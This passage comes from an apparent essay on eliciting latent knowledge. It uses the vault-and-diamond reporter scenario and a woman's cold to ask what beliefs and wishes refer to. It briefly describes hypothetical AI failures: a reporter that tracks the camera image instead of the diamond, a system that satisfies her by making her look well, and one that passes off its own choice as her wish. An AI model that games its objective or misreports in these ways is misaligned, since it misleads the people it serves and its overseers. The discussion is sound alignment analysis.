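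Looking inside the AI could help a good deal with the vault. The translator and the simulator give the same answers in training, but the translator uses whatever represents the diamond, while the simulator uses the predicted video. If we can change each of these inputs separately and see which one affects the answer, we may be able to tell the two reporters apart without waiting for a theft that fools everyone.

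This kind of access would probably help less with the woman and her cold. Nobody has it to a human brain, as Chalmers points out. Even with it, the system might find only that the same brain state occurs with many different viruses and leads her to buy tissues and go to work as usual. That would support "a cold" over "rhinovirus A16", but her behaviour already does. In the Covid-19 case, her brain may contain nothing that settles the answer in advance.

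### What she will say and what she wants

The woman also wants to be rid of "it". The table compares four things "it" might be, assuming her belief and her wish are about the same thing. For each, it shows whether she should take back "It's just a cold" when she learns more, and what would satisfy her wish.

| What "it" is | She learns that it is a different cold virus | She learns that it is hay fever | What would satisfy her wish |
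|---|---|---|---|
| Her symptoms | Keeps her belief | Keeps her belief | A spray that stops her nose running, even if the infection continues |
| Rhinovirus A16 | Takes it back | Takes it back | Clearing that virus, even if another one keeps her in bed |
| A cold, whichever virus causes it | Keeps her belief | Takes it back | Getting over the illness |
| Whatever would make a doctor say that she has a cold | Keeps her belief | Keeps it, if a doctor would be fooled | Looking well to the doctor |

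The third row fits how most people would respond and gives the most sensible account of her wish. On the second row, a system could count as successful while she was still sneezing. On the fourth, it could succeed by making her look healthy, which would be like protecting the picture of the diamond.

The system may still need the name of the virus to predict how long she will be ill, but it needs her own category to predict what she will say when it gives her the result. Which description of her illness predicts most depends on what we want to predict, so we can't use that to choose the object of her belief.

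Her belief and her wish may also be about different things. She may believe that she has a cold but mainly want her nose to stop running before a concert. The spray would then give her what she wants without curing her. The system could find out what she wants by asking whether she would take something that stopped her symptoms but left her infectious. If she says no because she is visiting her grandmother, she wants more than relief from her symptoms.

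A more capable system might offer her an option she has never considered, such as a treatment that leaves the virus in her nose for life but makes it harmless to her and everyone else. She may not know whether that would count as being rid of her cold. The system can explain the treatment and ask her, which Conitzer's council could not do with the ants. But her answer may be a decision, like Robinson's about plantains, rather than a report of what she already wanted. If the system decided for her and claimed she had always meant this, it would be attributing its own choice to her.
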